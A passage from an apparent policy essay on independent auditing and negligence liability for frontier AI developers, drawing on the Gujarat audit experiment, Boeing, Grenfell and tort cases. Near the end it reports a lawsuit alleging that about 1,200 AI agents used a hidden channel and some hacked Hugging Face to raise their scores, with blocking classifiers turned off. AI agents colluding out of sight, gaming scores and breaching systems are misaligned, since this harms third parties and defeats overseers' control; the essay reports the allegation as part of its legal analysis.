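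The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting remained, with auditors still placing 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, a cut of 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern.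 Auditors had become more honest about all plants, but the Board reserved its harshest penalties mostly for the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

Pollution hardly changed across the cleaner three-quarters of the range, so there is no sign that better auditing led clean plants to relax. This is only weak evidence against a capping effect, because passing brought these plants no new reward or legal protection. The pollution estimate is also less secure than the honesty estimate. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and limiting the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

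Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The other parts plausibly depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients unless auditors were randomly assigned. They estimate the cost of the package at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

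In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in the choice. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. At the end of December 2025 the ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme. It is too early to tell whether random assignment works nationally, and it may not if the fees are too low to pay for real measurements.

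### What factory auditors write down

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each, and the study compared different audits of the same factory.

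Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams found about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven extra courses, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams recorded about 5 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 percent more. Auditors found slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

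Who pays has a much smaller effect here than the whole package had in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less power to punish a strict auditor. Nobody repeated these inspections, however, so the number of violations that every team missed is unknown. The finding on returning auditors is awkward for AI, where an assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, which would avoid repeating that work but risk a cosier relationship between assessor and developer.

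Short and colleagues also recall a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified to a respected labour standard in 2012. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. The standard prohibited locked exits, but the auditors passed a factory that broke the rule. When the standard is weak, a dangerous product can pass even if the assessor does everything right. The best-known certification disasters involved both weak standards and weak checks.

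### Breast implants that nobody opened

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP under European law. It said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

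The standard of the time partly supported that defence. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that a certifier with evidence of a problem must do everything necessary to investigate. France's supreme court applied this ruling in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors had stated that they checked PIP's records of raw materials, but they failed to compare its purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that further investigation might have shown that the two bore no relation to each other. European law now requires unannounced audits of device makers at least every five years.

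PIP had gone out of business, so the victims sued the certifier. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay some 1,700 women about $3,300 each. An appeal court cleared the company in 2015 and told the women to repay the money, but the 2018 ruling overturned that decision. Appeal courts contradicted one another in 2021, which led to four more supreme court decisions in May 2023 (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). In 2024 the supreme court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up suspicious facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025). Meanwhile the criminal courts had recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, as Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*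 (2018) reported.

The certifier's liability was therefore still in dispute fourteen years after the implants left the market. An inspector deciding in 2009 how closely to check a ledger would hardly have worried about a court judgment in 2024. Lawsuits eventually won compensation for some victims, but they were too slow and unpredictable to replace back-checks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Boeing selected and paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 company survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39 percent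 of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure.

The check failed because key FAA officials lacked important information. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and those officials didn't fully understand the change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 final report found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

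The standard was weak too. Accepted guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It also let Boeing rely on one sensor as long as it classed the malfunction as less than catastrophic. Even a fully independent assessor who applied those rules to Boeing's analysis might have approved the system. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with them, and ordered a review of the assumptions about pilots.

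### Grenfell Tower

The fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 spread mainly through Arconic cladding panels with a polyethylene core. The public inquiry's final report (2024) found that Arconic had known for more than a decade that these panels burned far worse when folded into "cassettes", the form used on the tower, than when riveted flat. Arconic kept the bad test results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which issued a certificate covering both forms. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test after fire-resistant boards were added to the test wall, and the published test report did not mention the boards.

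The inquiry blamed the manufacturers' dishonesty, but it also found that the Board had failed to manage the conflict between keeping customers and investigating them rigorously. The national accreditation service, which checks such certifiers, had relied too heavily on them to be candid. Adding an accreditor above the certifier therefore does little good if the accreditor also accepts what it is told without checking.

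Even honest certificates would have been misleading, because official guidance accepted the Class 0 rating for the outside of tall buildings. Laboratories award it after testing small samples, which reveal little about how a wall of plastic-cored panels will burn. Such panels burned violently in a large government test in 2001, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

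The inquiry recommended that manufacturers hand over the full testing history of each product, and that every certificate include all the test results behind it. AI needs the same rule, because a developer can otherwise run a dangerous-capability test ten times with different settings and give the auditor only the most reassuring result.

### What an AI auditor would see

PIP, Boeing and Arconic all withheld information, so an AI auditor's access matters as much as its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors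 see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use.

Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so any certificate issued in the next few years will depend partly on the developer's honesty. The paper has dozens of authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test frontier models. These testers know the work well, but their organisations could gain from a growing market for audits.

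Depending on the level, auditors would interview staff and have access to the inside of the model, the training process, governance records and records of how the company allocates its computing power. If a developer used far more computing power than its declared training runs and tests required, the auditor would have a reason to look for an undeclared model, much as PIP's gel purchases should have alerted its certifier. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise them, though somebody would have to check the summaries.

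The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. A developer then couldn't rely on an old pass for a more dangerous model.

### Who chooses, pays and licenses

Under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, each large developer would hire its own independent auditor every year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this auditor would test whether the developer follows its own safety framework. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, except that the factories there faced limits set by someone else.

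*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes using private auditors, with safeguards. They would disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. An accreditation programme would license them, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards could revoke their licences. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results support that urgency, because licensing, rotation and the threat of losing a licence all failed there while factories chose and paid their auditors.

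Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed the plan closest to the successful half of the experiment. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which ARI published in August 2026, proposes that government examiners conduct all examinations at first. Once enough capacity exists, each developer also picks a government-licensed private verifier. In the final phase, the government assigns a second verifier for each type of risk and still conducts some examinations itself. Developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier may earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A marked disagreement between two assessments triggers a review, which would work much like a back-check.

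ARI also lets private verifiers judge whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government may judge whether the framework is good enough. Other plans tend to merge these two questions. Separating them guards against inadequate frameworks as well as lax verification.

### Scarce experts, secrets and government testers

All these designs face the objection that few people can do the work. ARI accepts that no healthy market of verifiers exists and isn't sure one will ever emerge. Choosing at random among three firms offers much less protection than choosing among the dozens in Gujarat, and cooling-off periods would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers for a similar reason. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run service could be quicker to build and more independent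 than a private market. It would need to pay enough to compete with those laboratories for staff.

A second assessment also adds a security risk, because anyone with deep access to a model is a possible route for a spy or thief. In Gujarat, a back-check took little more than samples of wastewater and smoke, but repeating a test on a frontier model may require the version without safeguards, which a criminal would most like to steal. Governments have secure computers and people cleared to read intelligence on weapons, but Khan notes that the arrangements for using them in model testing mostly don't exist yet.

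Government testers have conflicts of their own. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop its test methods with the companies whose models it tests. The Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so a staff shortage could let a model out before testing was complete. Anthropic proposed days later that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails. A government that buys these models and wants its own industry to win may hesitate to use that power. It can also use it too freely. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified.

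The Grenfell inquiry wanted a new construction regulator to issue product certificates itself, but British ministers refused, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. For AI, the best compromise is probably for the government to assign and pay the assessors and for a separate team to repeat a sample of their tests. A similar arrangement worked in Gujarat. Doing this for AI would require enough qualified people for two teams, so it may have to start with the most dangerous capabilities.

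### Suing the assessor

The PIP rulings gave French certifiers a duty to people who had never hired them. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the duty appears to cover patients and distributors, and the manufacturer's fraud is not necessarily a defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. American law is less consistent. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for mere negligence to everyone who relied on their work, because the possible claims had no limit. But in 1969 a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had endorsed the shoes. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that victims of aircraft fires couldn't sue the federal government over the FAA's certification of the planes. If federal employees assess AI models, injured people may therefore have no claim against the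 assessor.

Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers could have some legal protection while government examiners cover the same ground, but would lose it once the public depended on their work. The initial protection might attract firms into the market. But assessors have even less money than developers to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of being sued over one would do little to deter them. Unlimited liability might also drive careful firms out of the market and leave those with little to lose. Compulsory insurance and a liability cap set at a large multiple of the assessor's fee would keep some of the deterrent without requiring assessors to insure against the full cost of a catastrophe.

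A false pass matters even more if certification protects developers from liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports only targeted safe harbours, for good-faith safety research and auditing, and says they must not create a liability gap. Granting broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would create one, because victims would lose their claim against the developer and get little assurance in return. It would also make the assessor's conflict of interest much worse. A Gujarati factory that obtained a false pass avoided a fine or a few weeks without electricity, whereas a developer with full protection could avoid billions of dollars in damages. ARI rules out the exchange, so even a developer that passed every examination would have no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour.

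## How courts treat compliance in negligence cases

Where no statute protects certified developers, judges and juries decide how much weight to give a certificate. Under the general American rule, meeting a standard helps a defendant but does not settle the case, although violating one can nearly settle it in the plaintiff's favor. A certified developer would therefore still have a legal reason to do more than its standard requires. The strength of that reason depends on how faithfully courts follow the rule and how often victims can prove the rest of their claim.

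### What a plaintiff has to prove

A person suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed a duty to people its users might attack, and that a reasonable developer would have installed better safeguards. It would also have to show that those safeguards would probably have stopped this attack, and that the attack injured patients or cost the hospital money.

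A standard matters most in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, which has no fixed definition. The developer would show the jury its certificate, and the hospital would look for a requirement the developer ignored or a safeguard that rival developers use. A standard can also help prove that the danger was foreseeable. If the standard requires tests for hacking ability, the developer can hardly claim that nobody expected hackers to use its model.

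In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under this approach, a developer is negligent if it skips a $2 million test that would have cut expected harm by $5 million, even if no standard includes it.

### The tugboats without radios

In a 1932 opinion reproduced in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, Hand had explained why an industry's habits can't settle whether a defendant was negligent. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug had a working radio. The crews' private sets were out of order, and the owner hadn't supplied any.

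In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not equipping its boats with radios, even though only one tug company did so. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

The decision itself was narrower than that sentence. Hand found no settled industry custom about radios, because some tugs carried them and some didn't, so he could side with the careful ones. Later courts have nevertheless adopted the broader principle, and Syfert counts 250 opinions that cite the case. One of them, from a federal court in Wisconsin in 2023, also quotes an appeals court's statement that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive". Another federal appeals court warned in 1996 that judges need a good reason before finding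 that a whole industry has lagged.

Negligence cases about frontier AI will often resemble the tug case. If two of the five leading developers use a safeguard and three don't, a plaintiff can point to the two as evidence that it was practical. The most careful companies therefore raise the legal risk for the others. A shared standard could weaken this pressure. If the founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI all adopted the same modest precautions, a plaintiff could no longer point to a more careful founder, and would probably have to persuade a court that the whole industry was negligent.

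### Why breaking a rule counts for more than keeping it

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises American case law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. *What Does Law Have to Do With It* (Kritchevsky, 2018) explains that standards written by private organisations count as custom. A voluntary AI certification standard would fall into this category.

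Section 16 takes the same approach to a defendant who obeyed a statute. A motorist who drives at the speed limit in a snowstorm may still be negligent, because the legislature set the limit as a minimum precaution for general conditions. Kritchevsky traces both rules to similar worries, that companies may take too few precautions out of self-interest and that lawmakers may pay too little attention to potential victims. According to one article behind the Restatement's position, industries also influence their regulators, and regulation changes too slowly to stay current.

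When a case involves no unusual circumstances, however, a judge can rule that a defendant who obeyed the statute wasn't negligent. Developers of frontier models would have trouble using this rule, because a new model can create dangers that the statute's drafters never considered. The rule would help them more with familiar problems, such as an ordinary data leak.

Courts treat violations much more harshly. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The jury decides only whether the defendant broke the law and thereby caused the injury, not whether the conduct was reasonable. Excuses include that the defendant took reasonable care to comply, or that complying would have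 been more dangerous than the violation.

Breaking a private standard isn't negligence per se, but Kritchevsky notes that it can become so once a legislature ratifies the standard. If a state wrote the Authority's rules into law, a developer that broke them might automatically be found to have failed to take reasonable care, while one that followed them would still have to defend its conduct. Existing state laws are harder to use this way. A developer that publishes its safety framework late has broken the law, but the delay probably didn't cause the accident. A developer would be more exposed to liability if it concealed a security breach and so left others open to a second attack.

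Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014) reports that many scholars consider the rules on how statutes affect injury claims muddled. But the rules fairly clearly give a company a strong reason to meet the legal minimum and a weaker reason to exceed it. Kolstad and colleagues recommended this combination on theoretical grounds, with a modest compulsory standard and a court that may still demand more.

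### Compliant manufacturers that lost

The best-known example is Grimshaw v. Ford. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The Pinto met federal fuel-system rules, which didn't cover rear impacts until the 1977 models. But Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could fail at around 20 miles per hour, and the court heard that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1981.

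In 1969, a four-year-old girl in Minnesota reached across an electric stove and her cotton flannelette pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but an official at the manufacturer had written the year before that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg" because its flannelette burned so easily. In Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson (1980), the state's supreme court upheld $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

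In both cases the manufacturer's own records showed that it knew the standard was inadequate, so its compliance looked like an excuse. The cases prove that a compliant company can lose heavily, but they do not show that this is common. Lawyers remember these verdicts because they were dramatic, and nobody knows how many similar claims failed, or never reached a court because a lawyer declined them on seeing that the product met the standard.

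Courts sometimes keep evidence of compliance from the jury. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. In Sullivan v. Werner, a carpenter fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the trial judge barred the manufacturer from telling the jury that the scaffold met federal and industry safety standards. The jury awarded $2.5 million. A divided Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 2023, reasoning that evidence of compliance concerns the manufacturer's conduct, while the jury must decide whether the product was dangerous. Many other states admit such evidence.

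It's uncertain whether strict product liability applies to AI models. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Plaintiffs are now testing this, as in Jane Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed against OpenAI in San Francisco, which combines negligence claims with strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. If courts accept the strict liability claims and follow Pennsylvania, a certificate would not help a developer defend against them.

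Legislators can also preserve the ordinary rule by statute. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) quoted the federal vehicle safety law, under which meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Even where evidence of compliance is admissible, plaintiffs' lawyers look for causes of the accident that the standard did not address. Berman & Simmons' *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations*, a law firm's advice on tactics, uses the example of fibreglass ladders. The industry standard concentrates on the flat section of the side rails, so a lawyer whose client fell when another part broke can ask the judge to exclude the standard as irrelevant. An AI certificate that covered only weapons and hacking would be equally irrelevant to a suit over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager.

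### Where compliance protects defendants

Doctors have traditionally had much better protection from negligence claims than manufacturers. In most American states, a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice wasn't negligent, because judges doubted that juries could evaluate medical decisions. That protection has weakened. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. The legal scholar Philip Peters surveyed the case law and found that by 2000 about a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom.

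Medical custom comes from a large profession with its own ethical code, whose members owe duties to their patients. Even if frontier AI development is at least as technical as medicine, as developers could argue, the customs of five competing companies are much more likely to reflect what they can do without falling behind their rivals, and the people they harm may be strangers who never used the product.

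Some states give manufacturers a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court assumes a compliant product was acceptable until the plaintiff proves otherwise. In Texas, the presumption applies only if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. The plaintiff can overcome it by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator. In 2024 the presumption decided a case in which the Texas Supreme Court overturned a verdict of roughly $26 million against Honda over a seat belt that met the federal standard, because the plaintiff hadn't proved the standard inadequate. Frontier AI has no mandatory federal safety standard of this kind, and a private certificate wouldn't trigger the presumption.

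The UK Supreme Court gave employers more protection in Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011). Stephanie Baker had lost some of her hearing after years in a knitting factory, where she worked in noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code set the limit at 90, averaged over the working day. The code described this as the maximum acceptable level rather than a desirable one, and experts already knew that some workers would suffer hearing damage below it. The court decided by three to two that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s, when new rules with a lower threshold were on the way.

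Baker is the clearest example of a court letting a standard cap what the law requires. For more than a decade, employers who met the 90-decibel limit had no legal reason to protect workers from noise below it, though the harm was foreseeable. The majority thought it unfair to expect an average employer to know better than an official code written by specialists.

### Companies that know more than the standard

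That reasoning doesn't cover an employer that does know better. The trial judge in Baker found that two large companies had understood the risk sooner than most and should have protected their workers from the start of 1985, five years before ordinary employers had to. The Supreme Court majority restored the trial judge's conclusions, applying a principle from a 1968 English case. Under that principle, an employer may follow a recognised practice unless newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad, but an employer with greater than average knowledge may have to take greater than average precautions. American courts can reach the same result, because section 12 of the Restatement counts a defendant's superior knowledge among the circumstances that determine reasonable care.

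Frontier developers almost always know more than the people who write their standards. They test a new model for months before outsiders can use it, and they see the results of dangerous-capability tests first. Suppose a standard written in 2026 assumes that models can't plan a cyberattack without expert help, and a developer's tests in 2027 show that its newest model can. Under the reasoning in Baker, that developer could no longer rely on the standard, even with a valid certificate. A start-up that adapted the model and never saw those tests would have a better claim to protection.

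One objection is that this rewards ignorance. The two companies in Baker became liable earlier because they had learned more, and a developer might decide not to run a test whose results a plaintiff could later show a jury. That strategy has limits, because a company must keep up with what others in its field know, the European code and the state laws require some testing, and a court could find the failure to test negligent in itself. None of these limits applies to exploratory research into dangers that nobody else has thought of. There, the fear of creating evidence could lower safety effort, which is a reason to consider the narrow protection for good-faith safety research that *Frontier AI Auditing* supports.

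Experiments suggest the fear is reasonable. The economist Kip Viscusi gave several hundred people eligible for jury service a case in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement. The mock jurors awarded punitive damages even when the company had carefully weighed the cost against the expected deaths. They awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on each life, although a higher value would normally justify more safety spending. They may have treated the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

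### What judges and juries do in practice

Courts may also drift from the official rule without announcing it. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and four colleagues looked for such drift in a sample of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether each judge mentioned an employer's formal structures, such as a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy, and whether the judge treated them as relevant. They also looked for what they called judicial deference, in which a judge infers from the existence of a policy that the employer didn't discriminate, without asking whether the policy works. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power or when the legal theory required the judge to assess how the organisation worked.

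Edelman's explanation builds on Meyer and Rowan's account of symbolic structures. A vague law forbids discrimination without specifying how employers can show that they comply. Employers respond by adopting policies and procedures, which their lawyers and personnel managers promote as good practice. After some years nearly every respectable employer has them, and judges come to see them as evidence of compliance. Companies thereby help define the law that is supposed to control them, a process Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

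The same thing could easily happen with frontier AI. "Reasonable care" is as vague as "discrimination", developers have already written the safety frameworks, and few judges can tell a good dangerous-capability test from a useless one. A judge who sees a certificate, a safety committee and a 60-page framework may be tempted to accept them as evidence of reasonable care without investigating further. If that became normal, compliance would partly shield developers from liability even though the common-law rule had not formally changed.

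However, employment cases differ from accident cases. Judges decide many discrimination claims from written filings before trial, while juries usually decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. Discrimination is also hard to see, so an employer's policy may be the most concrete evidence available, whereas a negligence suit starts with an injury that the defendant's precautions failed to prevent. The coding also couldn't show how often judges were right to trust a policy, since some of those policies may have worked well.

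There is little evidence on how jurors weigh compliance. In a 2018 study, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked ordinary Americans what amounts of various everyday things were average, ideal and reasonable. The "reasonable" amount usually fell between the other two. Jurors who think this way would expect a developer to do somewhat better than its industry's normal practice. That expectation is close to the official rule. But Tobia's participants didn't hear experts or lawyers, and a real jury might find an auditor's testimony very persuasive.

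A 1995 study of 259 medical malpractice claims from two insurers found that written practice guidelines played a part in only 17, and that they were used more often as evidence against the doctor than in the doctor's favour. Standards may therefore be more useful to plaintiffs than companies expect. However, the count leaves out patients who never sued because the doctor had followed the guidelines, so it understates how much guidelines protect doctors.

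### Standards a court could use now

A judge hearing a negligence case against a frontier developer today would find many documents but few specific requirements. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force through the common law. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper is right that a court can admit the framework as evidence. But the framework, like ISO/IEC 42001, mostly describes how an organisation should manage risk, and a plaintiff usually needs to name a particular precaution that the developer failed to take.

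The European Code of Practice is more useful for that purpose. It isn't law in the United States, but a signatory that gives outside evaluators twenty business days with a model before releasing it in Europe will struggle to convince an American jury that doing the same in the United States was impractical. Meta, which didn't sign, would be in the position of the tug owner without radios, because a plaintiff could use its competitors' practice to show that the precaution was feasible.

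Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation reduces a careful developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said that records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure. These are expert opinions about likely outcomes. The records would also have to show good decisions, since Ford's crash tests were well documented and that did not protect the company.

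A developer's own safety framework could be the most damaging document against it. If a company promised to test every model for hacking ability and skipped the test on the one that caused the harm, most American courts would let the jury hear about the skipped test, although a company's internal rule doesn't set the legal standard. The framework also shows that the company foresaw the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, which adds to the pressure that fines under California's SB 53 already create. But the courts also create pressure to promise more, because a framework much weaker than those of rivals is evidence that the company departed from industry practice.

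In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't prove that a defendant was negligent by pointing to safeguards it added after the accident. A developer can therefore fix a problem quickly without conceding the case, though its rivals then have to explain why they haven't done the same.

### The suits against OpenAI and its rivals

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The case has drawn more attention than any other, but it is not a negligence case. LASST alleges that about 1,200 AI agents communicated through a hidden channel during a hacking test and that about 700 of them joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their scores. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had run the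 test without the classifiers meant to block high-risk hacking. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible for the intrusion but calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and, by doing so, the state's Unfair Competition Law. It wants an order against further unauthorised access, not damages. The computer crime law applies to someone who acts "knowingly", and Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges actual knowledge or wilful blindness by OpenAI's staff. That could be hard to prove about an attack that the company says it didn't intend. A certificate would have little direct bearing on this question, since a company can follow every procedure in a standard and still know what its agents are doing.

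The suit also relies on AB 316, a California law separate from SB 53 that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central provision, which bars a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes that defence but doesn't create liability by itself, and developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

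No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December. Hugging Face isn't a party, but it has sent OpenAI its own demand for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. If that demand led to a negligence suit, OpenAI's safety practices would become central. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm created during a developer's tests escapes and damages other people's machines. They thought existing law would plausibly make the developer liable for careless containment. In a negligence suit, OpenAI would find it hard to defend running the test without classifiers if rivals kept theirs on, or if its own rules required them.

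On 12 November, four advocacy groups filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now run Elon Musk's AI business. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

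An order to stop development would be an extraordinary remedy, and these suits may well fail. The quotations would hurt the company more in an ordinary negligence case, where they would help prove that it foresaw the harm. As with internal safety research, a company that speaks openly about risk gives plaintiffs evidence that a silent rival does not.

A plaintiff suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that the shooting wasn't foreseeable because it couldn't have known what he planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court agrees that a developer owes no duty in such cases, the plaintiff will lose without the court considering whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Developers would then need neither a certificate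 nor a safe harbour to avoid liability for similar crimes.

### Proving that the developer's failure caused the harm

Causation was easy to prove in the tugboat case. Four other tows had heard a milder forecast and taken shelter, and the captain of the Montrose testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening warning. Victims of AI misuse will rarely have such evidence. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

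Even a victim who identifies the model must usually show that the developer's failure more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a developer negligently leaves out a safeguard that would have stopped 30 percent of attackers. In any single case, the safeguard would probably not have helped, so the victim loses. If every victim's case is the same, the developer pays nothing, although its negligence caused 30 percent of the harm. Some courts award partial compensation for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases, but they have been reluctant to extend this approach to other kinds of cases. A regulator or auditor can require the safeguard without proving what would have happened in a particular attack.

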